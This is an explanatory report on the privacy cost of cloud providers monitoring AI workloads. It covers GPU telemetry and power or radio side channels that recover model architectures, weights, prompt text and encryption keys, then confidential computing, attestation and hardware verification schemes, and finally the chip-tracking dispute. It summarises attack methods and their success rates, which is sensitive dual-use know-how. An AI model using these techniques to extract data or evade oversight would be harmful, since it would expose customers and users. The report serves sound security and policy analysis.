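Chaudhuri and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA before publishing them. The company replied that customers should disable telemetry for sensitive uses, such as confidential computing and Multi-Instance GPU, a feature that divides one GPU among several customers. It also said it was cautiously evaluating how much more telemetry it could safely expose.

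This reply is hard to reconcile with the idea that power and temperature data are harmless. It also creates a conflict between customers and monitors, because a customer who follows NVIDIA's advice protects its model from its neighbors but also removes the readings a provider would need to classify its workload.

Some machines are not set up as advised. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) divided an A100 GPU with Multi-Instance GPU and found that a program without administrator rights, confined to one small partition, could read the power draw of the whole chip.

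Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest letting only administrators read power and temperature, while ordinary users keep utilization and memory figures. That would not stop the provider, which is the administrator, and it might stop only some neighbors. Fu and colleagues describe an earlier attack, *Veiled Pathways*, that identified a victim's language model from the data traffic between the GPU and its host machine, another of the nine readings in Rahman and Tajdari's classifier. On NVIDIA's GH200, *PAGE404* (2026) used a shared record of memory accesses to work out which language model another customer was running and how long its inputs and outputs were.

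### Radio emissions and model weights

External instruments can reveal more detail than a GPU's built-in sensors. Gargiulo and Kulp, who used a probe for oversight, note that the built-in sensors update tens of times a second, while an external probe can take millions of samples a second.

ModelSpy reads the radio emissions of GPUs. Xiao, Feng and colleagues, in *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (2026), report that it correctly identified the layers of unfamiliar networks with 97.6% accuracy and their detailed settings with 94.0%. It worked up to six meters away and through walls, but it does not recover weights. Unlike the Energon classifier, it did not need the target model in its library, because the researchers had trained it on many randomly generated designs. They tested it on five consumer GPUs running inference, whereas a hall of thousands of data-center GPUs would emit far more overlapping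 signals.

Weights are harder to get. In *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, a survey of side channels, Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025) point out that an encryption key is short, while a neural network may have billions of parameters, and these may leak differently in each layer. Modern GPUs also do many calculations at once, which adds noise to every measurement.

Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, recovered all 288 weights in one layer of a tiny image network, using a probe right beside the chip of a small NVIDIA computer. They then tried a language model with about a billion parameters, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, running on a consumer GPU, and measured from a meter away through glass. They tried to recover only three of its weights and assumed they already knew the seven next to each one. After two million recordings, the true value ranked first among 5,106 possible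 values for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for the third.

Horvath and colleagues conclude that the long-range leak is real but not yet practical to exploit, and that extracting a whole model remains difficult even at close range. Customers who adapt an open model may be more exposed than those who train one from scratch, because a common method of fine-tuning changes only a small set of weights, and a thief who has the public model would need to steal only those.

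A processor's emissions can also reveal what users ask. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) recovered the tokens a model was writing, and the gist of the user's request, from the emissions of a processor in a small local device. The device served one model to one user. This matters because whether a slow measurement could capture the text depends on how much text the chip handles.

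### How much a reading can carry

The most information a set of readings can carry per second is

R = n × b × f

where n is the number of readings, b is the number of bits in each and f is how many times a second someone takes them. Suppose each of the nine counters carries a full 16 bits, enough for 65,536 different values and more than most of them need. Read once a second, they carry at most 9 × 16 × 1 = 144 bits per second.

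Suppose the GPU runs a popular chatbot and writes 2,000 tokens a second for many users at once. Language is partly predictable, so assume each token carries only 5 bits of new information. The chip then produces 10,000 bits of text a second. The counters can carry at most 1.4% of that, so no analysis could recover the conversations from them.

This protection depends heavily on how often someone reads the counters:

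| Measurement of one chip | Most it can carry per second | Compared with 10,000 bits of text |
|---|---|---|
| Nine counters, once a second | 144 bits | 1.4% |
| Nine counters, seven times a second | 1,008 bits | 10% |
| Nine counters, 50 times a second | 7,200 bits | 72% |
| One power probe, a million times a second (16 bits per sample) | 16 million bits | 1,600 times as much |

A rule that let providers read hardware counters could therefore protect users by capping readings at one per second. If the rule only listed the permitted counters, providers would still choose how often to read them, which matters more.

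By the same arithmetic, the limit on how much data the counters can carry barely protects a model's architecture. If a model has up to 128 layers, up to 128 heads and one of 256 possible widths, 22 bits are enough to describe all three, and one chip's counters could carry about 1.1 billion bits over a 90-day rental. The architecture can therefore be recovered if the readings vary with it in a way someone can decode, as they did in the Energon experiment.

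The limit on text also weakens when one person has the GPU to herself. A freelancer chatting with her own model at 20 tokens a second produces about 100 bits of text a second, less than the 144 the counters could carry. The calculation therefore no longer rules out recovering her conversation from the counters, but it doesn't show that anyone could. Most of the capacity goes unused, since a reading such as memory in use may hardly change for hours. The counters would, however, show plainly when she was working and how long each answer took.

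A large model spread over many chips raises a similar problem, because every chip has its own counters. If 70 chips together generated only 2,000 tokens a second, their counters could carry 10,080 bits, slightly more than the text. In practice, that many chips would usually generate much more text, so the original limit would hold.

### Models that send words to different experts

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which makes users' words easier to recover from hardware measurements. Such a model divides some of its layers into many small subnetworks called experts. In each of these layers, a router picks a few experts for each token and skips the rest, which saves a lot of computation. DeepSeek-V2 Lite, for example, has 64 experts in a layer and uses six of them for each token.

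The router chooses experts according to the token and its context, so the list of chosen experts carries information about the text. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, tested how much of the text can be recovered from that list. They ran 100 million tokens of web text through gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with 24 layers, each of which picks four of 32 experts for each token. They then trained a second model to predict the text from the list of choices alone.

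It recovered 91.2% of the tokens exactly in 32-token passages it had not seen. A simpler version that looked at one token at a time recovered 63.1%, so much of the success came from context.

Identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes about 17.6 bits. Nuriyev and Kulp estimate that the choices of experts carry up to 206 bits per token. The true figure is lower because the choices in different layers overlap, but they can still carry more than enough information to identify the token. By comparison, nine counters read once a second carry at most 0.07 bits for each token a busy chatbot processes.

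Nuriyev and Kulp started with a complete record of the model's expert choices and did not try to obtain one from a running chip. They also did not test passages of hundreds of tokens or use a decoder built for one model on another. When they added random errors to the record, the decoder was less accurate but still recovered part of the text. They recommend that companies protect records of expert choices as carefully as the text itself.

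Someone sharing a machine with the model may be able to get part of such a record. *MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) inferred expert activity from detailed performance counters on GPUs and from other traces on processors. The researchers report inferring patients' private inputs from health records with a 99.8% success rate and reconstructing 92.8% of the models' responses. The observer had to share hardware with the victim and have practiced on the same model beforehand.

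The two results differ because a model reads a prompt and writes an answer in different ways. When the model reads a prompt, the chip processes all the tokens together, so an observer sees only how many tokens each expert received. That is often enough to reveal the topic. In DeepSeek-V2 Lite, prompts about the common cold and about hemophilia put a measurably different load on 353 of the model's 1,664 experts. Prompts about liver cancer and colon cancer differed on only 85. When the model writes, the chip processes one token at a time, so an observer can see which experts each token uses.

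Ding and colleagues used detailed GPU counters from a profiling tool, whereas providers normally collect readings once a second. On a busy chip, each of those readings combines the work of about 2,000 tokens, so it could not show which experts handled which token. Nuriyev and Kulp point out that a data center may place different experts on different GPUs, so anyone who can see which GPUs are active, such as the provider, learns something about which experts the model used. One-second averages would probably reveal the general mix of topics at most, but nobody has measured this.

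### A user's age from the power draw

An observer who cannot recover a conversation may still learn a fact about the person who wrote it. A person's age, for example, takes less than seven bits to record, so the limit on how much text an observer can recover does not protect it.

Fu and colleagues tested this on IBM's Granite 4.0 H Tiny, a mixture-of-experts model that condenses earlier conversation into a fixed-size block of numbers and keeps it for later requests. What a user wrote earlier therefore affects which experts the model uses later, and so how long the chip stays busy, even when the later request contains nothing private. A program without administrator rights read the power draw of the whole GPU 50 times a second and recorded when the work ended.

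The researchers used this to estimate the ages of 60 fictional people whose online comments they had fed to the model. Their average error was 7.8 years, compared with 11.3 years if they had guessed the same typical age for everyone. That version of the experiment isolated the effect of the stored block of numbers. When the service kept each person's full history, as a real one would, the error was 9.6 years, a much smaller improvement.

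The method needed a known model, several minutes of repeated requests for each person, and comparison conversations for calibration. A provider that only recorded its customers' counters would have none of these. Still, the test shows that power readings taken at a rate ordinary GPU sensors support can reveal personal information. Fu and colleagues advise companies that divide GPUs among customers to treat whole-chip power draw as customer data.

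### Encryption keys from processor counters

The computers that host GPUs also have ordinary processors with their own performance counters, which record events such as completed instructions or divisions. Cloud providers have legitimate reasons to use these counters, for example to find out why a machine is slow.

Some AMD processors can run a customer's virtual machine in encrypted form so that the provider cannot read its memory. Gast, Weissteiner and colleagues found in *CounterSEVeillance* (2025) that the provider's software could still see 228 kinds of counter event. Using three of these counters, they could tell which way the customer's program went at each decision that depended on a secret. In one test, they recovered a complete 4,096-bit RSA key, which protects encrypted connections and digital signatures, from a single use in less than eight minutes. They repeated this with all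 ten of their test keys. In another test, they recovered six-digit login codes in about 31 guesses on average, out of a million possible codes.

AMD had argued that counters reveal which code is running but not the data, and had excluded attempts to identify software from its security promises. The results contradict the claim about data. AMD confirmed them and planned extra protection for the counters. The leak depended on the provider's software controlling the virtual machine step by step and reading the counters for single instructions, so it doesn't show that averages over longer periods are dangerous. But a rule that permitted "performance counters" without setting a time scale could allow both one-second averages and the detailed readings needed to steal keys.

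Processor counters may also reveal something about the data a model learned from. *TranScope* (2026) used them to distinguish text in a model's training set from random sequences, with more than 90% accuracy in most cases. If this worked in general, it would put at risk a customer's choice of training data and the privacy of the people in it. But a model may react differently to real sentences and random sequences whether or not it has seen the sentences. A convincing test would compare training documents with similar documents the model had never seen. The models were also small, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters.

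### What each level of access exposes

The experiments support a rough ranking of the four levels below direct access to code and data:

| Level of access | What it can expose | Main limit of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Account and billing records | The most computing a customer can have used | None for the arithmetic, but the customer may have used much less |
| Hardware counters, once a second | Whether a chip is training; probably the choice among known models | Researchers took the model-identifying readings seven times a second |
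| Kernel-level profiles and other detailed counters | Topics of prompts, much of the answers, encryption keys | The observer prepared on the same model or program |
| Fast power or radio measurements | Architecture, a few weights, users' words on small devices | Small models and single chips |

Monitoring hardware counters therefore carries fairly little risk of exposing the text that a busy service processes, but a much greater risk of exposing a customer's trade secrets. A provider could not honestly call the counters harmless, but it could tell customers that the readings may identify the model and that it takes them too slowly to recover users' conversations from a chip that serves many people.

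The table contains little evidence about customers training large models on thousands of chips, who are the main subject of monitoring proposals. The researchers who identified architectures worked with inference on single GPUs, and the biggest machine in Rahman and Tajdari's own tests had eight GPUs. Data from large clusters is scarce even for the simpler question of whether training is happening. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) used artificial power data generated from a mathematical model because real data was not available.

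Large training runs are visible in a data center's power draw. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, the power draw rose or fell by tens of megawatts as thousands of chips started or paused together, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). These changes reveal the timing of a run, but not necessarily the model's design.

To learn more, an observer would have to interpret the rhythm of training. Suppose the power draw of the company with 1,000 H200 chips repeats every four seconds, once for each training step. If the chips run at 30% of their peak speed, each step takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. The earlier formula for a whole training run, C ≈ 6 × N × D, also holds for a single step if D is the number of tokens processed in that step. The observer knows C but not D or the number of parameters, N. A model with 100 billion parameters learning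 from 2 million tokens per step fits, and so does one with 50 billion parameters learning from 4 million. In a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only the parameters each token uses, so the model's full size would stay hidden even if the observer could work out N.

Readings taken once a second would not show individual layers. A 100-layer model runs forward and then backward through its layers in each four-second training step, which leaves about 20 milliseconds per layer in each direction. But a 48-day run repeats that step about a million times, so an observer could average out the noise and combine the result with other clues, such as memory use and traffic between chips, to narrow down the number of parameters.

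Google, Microsoft and Amazon could find out which of these effects is stronger, because they have readings from their own training runs and know the designs of those models. They could train a classifier on readings from some runs and test whether it recovers the model design used in another. A classifier that did so would also work on their customers' runs.

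## Checking a workload without seeing it

Hardware readings can expose far more than most rules require. A rule may depend only on whether a customer trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but a provider that checks this through telemetry collects billions of numbers, which may also identify the model's design. Some researchers therefore want the chip, or a device attached to it, to do the check and release only a yes or no. Chips on sale today can do part of this, but nobody has built a complete system that a regulator could rely on.

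### Sealing out the provider

Confidential computing keeps a provider from reading a customer's prompts, model weights or code while a chip processes them, though the provider can still turn the machine off. The workload runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the machine. The hardware encrypts the environment's host-processor memory with keys that the provider's software never holds. On a server with NVIDIA's B200 chips, the protection also covers the GPUs and the links between them.

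Confidential computing also limits what a provider can monitor. Pattern Labs, a security company, and Anthropic explain in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) that a trusted execution environment disables counters, traces and other debugging tools, because anyone who could use them could watch the program run. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's profiler still started on a B200 in confidential mode, but kernel tracing turned off automatically and some of the chip's timers returned negative durations. NVIDIA has also advised customers with sensitive workloads to turn telemetry off. A provider that offers confidential computing therefore loses kernel-level profiles and may lose the hardware counters. It keeps its billing records and can still use its power meters, since Asad and Grunseid found that confidential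 mode did not raise a GPU's energy use.

Confidential computing keeps a customer's data from governments as well as from the provider. As Heim and colleagues point out, a government cannot compel a provider to hand over data that the provider cannot read. This is a problem for regulators, because the developers of the largest models have the most to protect and so the strongest reasons to use confidential computing. Banning it for large workloads would be a poor solution, because governments also want to keep powerful models from foreign spies. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a report from RAND, a research organization, that strongly recommends confidential computing for the models most worth stealing. The more promising approach is to let customers keep using it and have the protected machine produce evidence about the workload.

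### How a chip proves what it is running

Remote attestation lets a distant party, the verifier, check what software a machine is running. It works in four steps:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key into each chip and certifies the matching public key. Only the chip can sign with the secret key, but anyone can use the public key to check a signature.
2. As the machine starts, the hardware calculates a hash of each piece of software. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash. Together the hashes form the machine's measurement.
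3. The verifier sends a random number. The chip puts the number and the measurement into a report and signs it. The random number shows that nobody has recycled an old report.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with the hashes of software it has already approved. If they match, it can send the machine a secret, such as the key that unlocks a model's weights.

The server that Asad and Grunseid tested needs such a report from its Intel processor and one from each NVIDIA GPU. The GPU releases the keys for its encrypted connections only after both the processor and GPU reports have passed the check.

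Attestation identifies the software but cannot show that it is well written or trustworthy. A verifier that approves a faulty program will receive a valid report that the program is running. Someone therefore has to read the source code and confirm that the running program came from it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same source code separately and checks that the results are identical.

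A regulator can use the same signature. A small extra program inside the sealed environment could observe the workload and write a statement such as "inference only" or "under 10²⁶ operations". The chip would sign the statement together with the measurement of the program that wrote it. The regulator could then confirm that the approved program produced the statement, but would learn nothing else about the workload. Heim and colleagues suggested in 2024 that customers could prove facts about their workloads this way, but noted that nobody had fully validated the technique in production. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried a related use in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, running safety tests on a model under confidential computing.

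How often the chip signs a statement matters as much as what the statement contains. A label every 30 seconds would reveal the timing of a company's training runs, just as an ordinary classifier's output would, but a single statement at the end of the quarter would reveal almost nothing to a competitor.

The company with 1,000 H200 chips would not need even that signed statement, because its invoice already proves that it could not have reached 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. A customer with 20,000 of the same chips could have performed about 1.5 × 10²⁶. If it used most of them to answer users' questions, it could clear itself with a signed statement but not with its invoice alone.

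### Three parties who do not trust one another

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design shows how attestation can work among parties with conflicting interests. The model's owner doesn't want anyone to copy it, the user doesn't want anyone to read their prompts, and the provider that owns the machines wants to assure both that it cannot see the model or the prompts. But the chip needs the model's weights and the prompt in readable form at the same time. Homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, would avoid this, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for AI inference.

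Their solution is a small program that runs in the sealed environment and can load any model. It contains no secrets, so all three parties can read its source code and check the build. The provider starts the program and copies in the model's encrypted weights. The program then creates a temporary key pair and sends the public key, in an attestation report, to a server that holds the key to the weights. The server checks the report and encrypts the weights' key so that only this sealed environment can open it. The user's device checks a similar report and encrypts the prompt in the same way. The program decrypts the weights and the prompt, runs the model and returns an encrypted answer.

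This moves trust without eliminating it. All three parties still rely on the makers of the processor and the GPU, and on the provider's guarantee that nobody has stolen the signing keys. The model owner could most easily run the key server from its own account with the same provider, but an intruder who took over that account could change the rule about who receives the key. A key server inside the sealed environment removes this risk but is harder to build.

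A regulator could join as a fourth party without asking for much more. If auditors confirm that the program can run a model but cannot change its weights, a report that the chip ran only this program amounts to a signed statement of "inference only", so the regulator doesn't need a classifier or guesses based on power draw. But the report describes the software at launch, so the regulator also has to know that the chip ran nothing else on other days. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists possible remedies, including a tamper-resistant counter that records any time the chip runs without approved software, and requests for a report at random times. The Pattern Labs and Anthropic design covers only inference. For training, the auditors would have to approve software that the developer changes constantly and regards as one of its main secrets.

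### What the seal costs

Sealing costs some performance, and how much depends mainly on the workload and the software:

| Test | Hardware | Cost of confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Inference with a 229-billion-parameter model, well configured (Asad and Grunseid) | Four or eight B200s | About 1.5% with four, 3% with eight |
| Inference with unmodified software or very short answers (Asad and Grunseid) | B200s | 30–40% |
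| Training (Asad and Grunseid) | Eight B200s | 10–13% |
| Inference with two smaller models (Wang and colleagues) | One H100 | 15–17% fewer tokens per second |
| Inference while repeatedly swapping models (Martínez Ibarra and colleagues) | One H100 | 31–41% lower throughput |

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, also found that users waited 22% to 28% longer for the first word of an answer. The throughput differences they report, 17.7% and 21.1%, are percentages of the slower, sealed speed. As a percentage of the unsealed speed, the loss is the 15% to 17% in the table. The same conversion applies to the 45% to 70% advantage for unsealed chips that Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*.

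Asad and Grunseid traced the slowdown to communication. The arithmetic on a sealed GPU runs at nearly full speed, but the machine must encrypt data on its way to the chip and between chips, and each kernel takes at least 12 millionths of a second longer to launch. In a synthetic test that launched about 181 kernels per step, the sealed GPU took 2.4 times as long as an ordinary one. When the researchers bundled all the launches into one, it took only 4% longer. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues measured such a large loss because swapping models requires repeatedly moving encrypted weights onto the GPU.

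The less favorable figure for training matters most to regulators. Eight GPUs training together exchange data constantly, and encrypting that traffic accounted for the entire 10–13% overhead. On a run of 10²⁶ operations costing about $520 million, the same percentage would add $52 million to $68 million. The true cost could be higher, because such a run uses thousands of machines. Asad and Grunseid tested only one, and they expect traffic between machines to be harder to protect. A developer might accept this expense to stop a rival state from stealing its model, but would be less willing to pay it only to reassure a regulator.

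### Five ways to answer without showing

Researchers have proposed several ways to use sealed or monitored hardware as evidence about a workload. The proposals differ most in whom the two sides have to trust.

| Design | What leaves the machine | Whom or what both sides must trust | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification inside the chip | A signed label | The chip maker and the label's author | The parts exist; no published test of the whole |
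| Workload certificates | A signed record of what ran, or only the result of a check on it | The chip's built-in security | A limited open-source version |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Signed claims that combine data from many chips | An open design and an inspected supply chain | A concept that needs new hardware |
| Hashes of network traffic | Hashes, and later a few selected records for a secure facility | The guards around the building, but no single processor | A design, partly simulated |
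| Cryptographic proofs | A short mathematical proof | The mathematics and the checking software | Works for small models, at great cost |

#### A label from inside the chip

The simplest scheme would run a classifier like Rahman and Tajdari's inside the sealed environment and release only its verdict. Their method needs readings that the machine's owner cannot alter, and this scheme would supply them. A program inside the environment could also do better than their classifier, because it could examine the code directly.

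Baker and colleagues explain how a regulator could test a customer's workload while both keep their secrets. The regulator doesn't see the workload, and the customer doesn't see the test, which makes it harder to design a workload that fools it. The customer can still confirm that the test outputs only "pass" or "fail", so the test can leak almost nothing else. Keeping the test secret is valuable because Rahman and Tajdari's classifier did worst against disguises designed with full knowledge of how it worked.

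A customer cannot easily contest the result of a test it has never seen. Signed logs would help. Baker and colleagues suggest that the machine could sign a record of its activity, which the regulator's test could examine later under confidential computing. If the customer kept that record, encrypted, it would have evidence for an appeal and the provider would have nothing to leak. This could avoid a problem with ordinary telemetry, where deleting the readings protects the customer's secrets but destroys the evidence.

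#### Signed certificates

Baker, Kulp and colleagues, most of them at RAND, consider a harder case than a cloud rental, in which two rival states have agreed to limit AI and need to check each other's compliance. They cover only computing that uses thousands of chips for months.

Under this plan, the machine's owner declares each workload as it loads it, stating whether the job is training or inference and where in memory the weights and data will be. System software that both sides have approved then compares the declaration with the code and its behavior as it runs, because a cheater could disguise a set of weights as harmless output. The chips then sign a certificate, which might confirm that a model came from particular code and data, or that a text came from a particular model. Each chip also checks that the others in its cluster are running the approved software, so that nobody can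 add a chip that keeps no records.

Of the five approaches, this one gives the verifier the clearest view because the evidence comes from the chip doing the work, but it also depends most heavily on that chip's security. Researchers have repeatedly broken sealed hardware, including through physical attacks. Baker and colleagues call the industry's record "mixed at best" and doubt that the security features in current and next-generation chips are robust enough. A flaw in the hardware itself usually cannot be patched. In their example, replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

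The verifier also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, because the chain of signatures ends there. A Chinese verifier would have to trust NVIDIA, and an American one would have to trust Huawei. Inspectors could take apart a random sample of chips layer by layer and compare them with the published design, but this would be slow and expensive. An American regulator checking an American customer on NVIDIA chips doesn't have this trust problem.

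#### A second processor in a locked box

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, proposes enclosing an AI chip with a separate "guarantee processor" that does the checking. Everything going in or out of the chip passes through this processor, which can encrypt it, record it and sign claims about it.

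The processors in many enclosures could each record how much their own chip contributed to a training run, then jointly sign a statement such as "this model was trained with less than X total FLOP" (floating-point operations). This is useful when a customer splits a run among several providers, because billing records reveal the split only if the providers compare them. A competitor who saw the statement would learn only an upper limit on the run's size.

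If someone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets, including its signing key. Its owners could also choose to have it destroy the chip. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to be less secure and handle only simpler rules. Besides checking workloads, the processor could refuse to run those that broke a rule, and the chip could stop working if its owner failed to install regular software updates, for example every three months.

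#### Hashes of everything that enters and leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes monitoring a data center's cables instead of its AI chips. A device on every cable connecting the data center to the outside world would hash all the data passing through and send only the hashes to the verifier. The data center's operator would keep the data itself.

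Later the verifier could pick some of the hashes at random and demand the matching data. The operator could not substitute something else, because altered data would produce a different hash. The data would go to a secure facility, where computers would rerun the declared workload and check that it gave the same result, without showing the text to the verifier. If p is the share of false records and k is the number of records the verifier checks, the chance of finding at least one false record is

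P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, no matter how much data the center handles. But if only one in 100,000 is false, the same number of checks will find none about 97% of the time. Such low rates matter because someone smuggling out a secretly trained model might need much less than 0.1% of a large data center's traffic.

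In this design, neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied. Passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fiber, let each side see what the other's equipment sends, so the operator can confirm that only hashes reach the verifier. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. They have not yet tested the full setup.

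They also calculate that an operator could still leak data by hiding about 0.1 bits in each token, using the slight variation in a model's answers from run to run. In the worst case, a center with 200,000 GPUs could leak 40 million bits a second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Software that makes a model's answers exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage, and developers have started to release it. The building also needs physical guards, since the scheme fails if data can leave another way.

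The scheme poses a serious privacy risk to chatbot users. The operator has to keep everything the device hashed, including what users typed, for as long as the agreement requires. The verifier would never read it, but a thief might, and a government with a warrant could demand it, as police did with Google's location records. A design that hides the text from the regulator could therefore leave users worse off than one in which the provider collects coarse readings and deletes them.

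#### Mathematical proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. The developer publishes a commitment, a code that ties the developer to one set of weights without showing them. It then runs the model and produces a proof that the answer came from those weights. Anyone can check the proof quickly on an ordinary computer. The method needs no trusted chip, locked box or guarded building, but producing the proof takes an enormous amount of computing.

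zkLLM, a system that Sun, Li and Zhang published in 2024, took just under 15 minutes to prove one inference run of a 13-billion-parameter model, and the proof was less than 200 kilobytes. A modern GPU completes the run itself in about a second or less. In 2025 another system, zkGPT, proved a run of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in under 25 seconds.

Training is much harder to check. Kaizen, which Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, took about 15 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images for an image model with 10 million parameters. The 48-day training run in the earlier example has about a million steps. Proving that many one after another at Kaizen's speed would take nearly 30 years, even for a model 10,000 times smaller than the one in the example. Proofs could soon be useful for checking a few answers from a small model, but they would have to become many thousands of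 times faster to check a frontier training run.

#### What remains unaccounted for

A valid certificate or proof shows that a declared workload ran as described, but not that the customer ran nothing else on another machine. Baker and colleagues treat undeclared work as a separate problem, which rival states would have to address with inspections, power sensors, whistleblowers and spies.

A commercial provider is in a better position because it knows how many chips it has rented out and for how long. If a customer rents 1,000 chips for 90 days and its signed statements cover every chip for the whole period, it cannot have done undeclared work on them. The provider can therefore get the total from billing records and the type of work from the sealed machine, without seeing any telemetry. This does not cover work at other providers or in the customer's own data centers.

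### The dispute over backdoors

Some possible uses of a chip that can report on its user worry chip buyers. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain possible "backdoors" in the H20, which NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The regulator did not publish evidence of a backdoor, but it pointed to American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to have tracking functions, and to claims by American experts that NVIDIA already had the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely.

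On August 5, NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, published a statement that the company's GPUs do not have kill switches or backdoors and should not have them. He argued that hackers and hostile states would exploit any deliberate weakness. His example was the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device that gave the US government a way to decrypt protected phone calls. Researchers soon found flaws in it. Reber distinguished kill switches and backdoors from optional software that a user knowingly installs, such as a tool for finding a lost phone.

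Attestation can be a security feature or a form of surveillance, depending on who can demand the signed report and whether the user can refuse. NVIDIA sells it as a protection for customers, who normally decide who receives the report. But the same key could sign reports for a government if the law or the manufacturer required it.

#### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. The bill concerns a chip's location, not its workload. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the government could satisfy the bill through facility inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. In the signal method, a server at a known location would contact the chip and time its signed reply. Nothing travels faster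 than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than about 1,500 kilometers away.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, said in November that NVIDIA representatives had told him the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reported that the representatives had put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is consistent with the chips' design, which already includes signing keys.

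Congress has not passed the Chip Security Act. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export. The department would choose the mechanism and could settle for periodic inspections, which Rehman considers too weak because a smuggler could move the chips before the inspectors arrived.

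Negotiators are considering the bill for the annual defense act, and Rehman expects the act's final text in December. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for a group of chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which did not name the measures.

NVIDIA has begun to require some tracking itself. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported on December 1 that neoclouds outside the United States will have to use NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool verifies the identity and location of NVIDIA products so that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can audit them. It is far from a remote kill switch, and its stated purpose does not include checking workloads. But the requirement weakens the distinction in Reber's statement, because these companies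 can no longer choose whether to install the tool.

#### Open designs and the owner's consent

Baker and colleagues warn that unrestrained verification could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the entire design of their device so that anyone can look for hidden functions. They would also keep the mechanism that erases or destroys a chip separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

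An open design addresses the specific suspicion that China's regulator raised, because a buyer can check what the device does. Buyers would still have to confirm that the device they received matched the published design. Openness also does little to limit powers that are part of that design. In Petrie and colleagues' scheme, a chip could stop working unless its owner regularly installed an update. Whoever controls the updates could disable the chip by withholding one, even though the self-destruct mechanism has no remote trigger.

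The response is to limit who holds such powers. Petrie and colleagues would let different groups set the rules, from the chip's owner alone to several states acting together. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any enforcement. They also describe a licensing system that a verifier could observe but not veto. That version would give a regulator most of the information without the power to switch anything off, and it seems the easiest to justify for ordinary commercial customers.

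The owner's consent is a weaker safeguard in the cloud than it sounds. Petrie and colleagues would let users prove whatever they wish about their devices, or whatever the authorities ask them to prove, but a company that needs a license can hardly refuse the authorities. When a customer rents a chip, the provider owns it, but the report is about the customer. A provider could agree to a reporting rule and leave its customers to accept it or rent elsewhere.

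Unlike a privacy policy, attestation lets those customers verify what the reporting program will disclose. Before sending any data, a customer can request the machine's measurement, confirm that the program is the published version, and read its source code. If the provider later changes the program, the measurement will also change, and the customer's key server can withhold the weights.

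## How much detection each level of access buys

Signed statements from sealed chips are not ready to replace monitoring, so finding forbidden training today requires choosing among five levels of provider access, from account records to the customer's own code and data. Customers generally lose more privacy at each level, but the provider does not always detect much more.

### What Microsoft found in its own records

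On August 6, 2025, *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft's standard terms forbid this use. The company announced a review on August 15 and disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services on September 25.

In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had never looked at content belonging to its customer, the Israeli defense ministry. The reviewers used Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These records supported parts of the newspaper's account, such as the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

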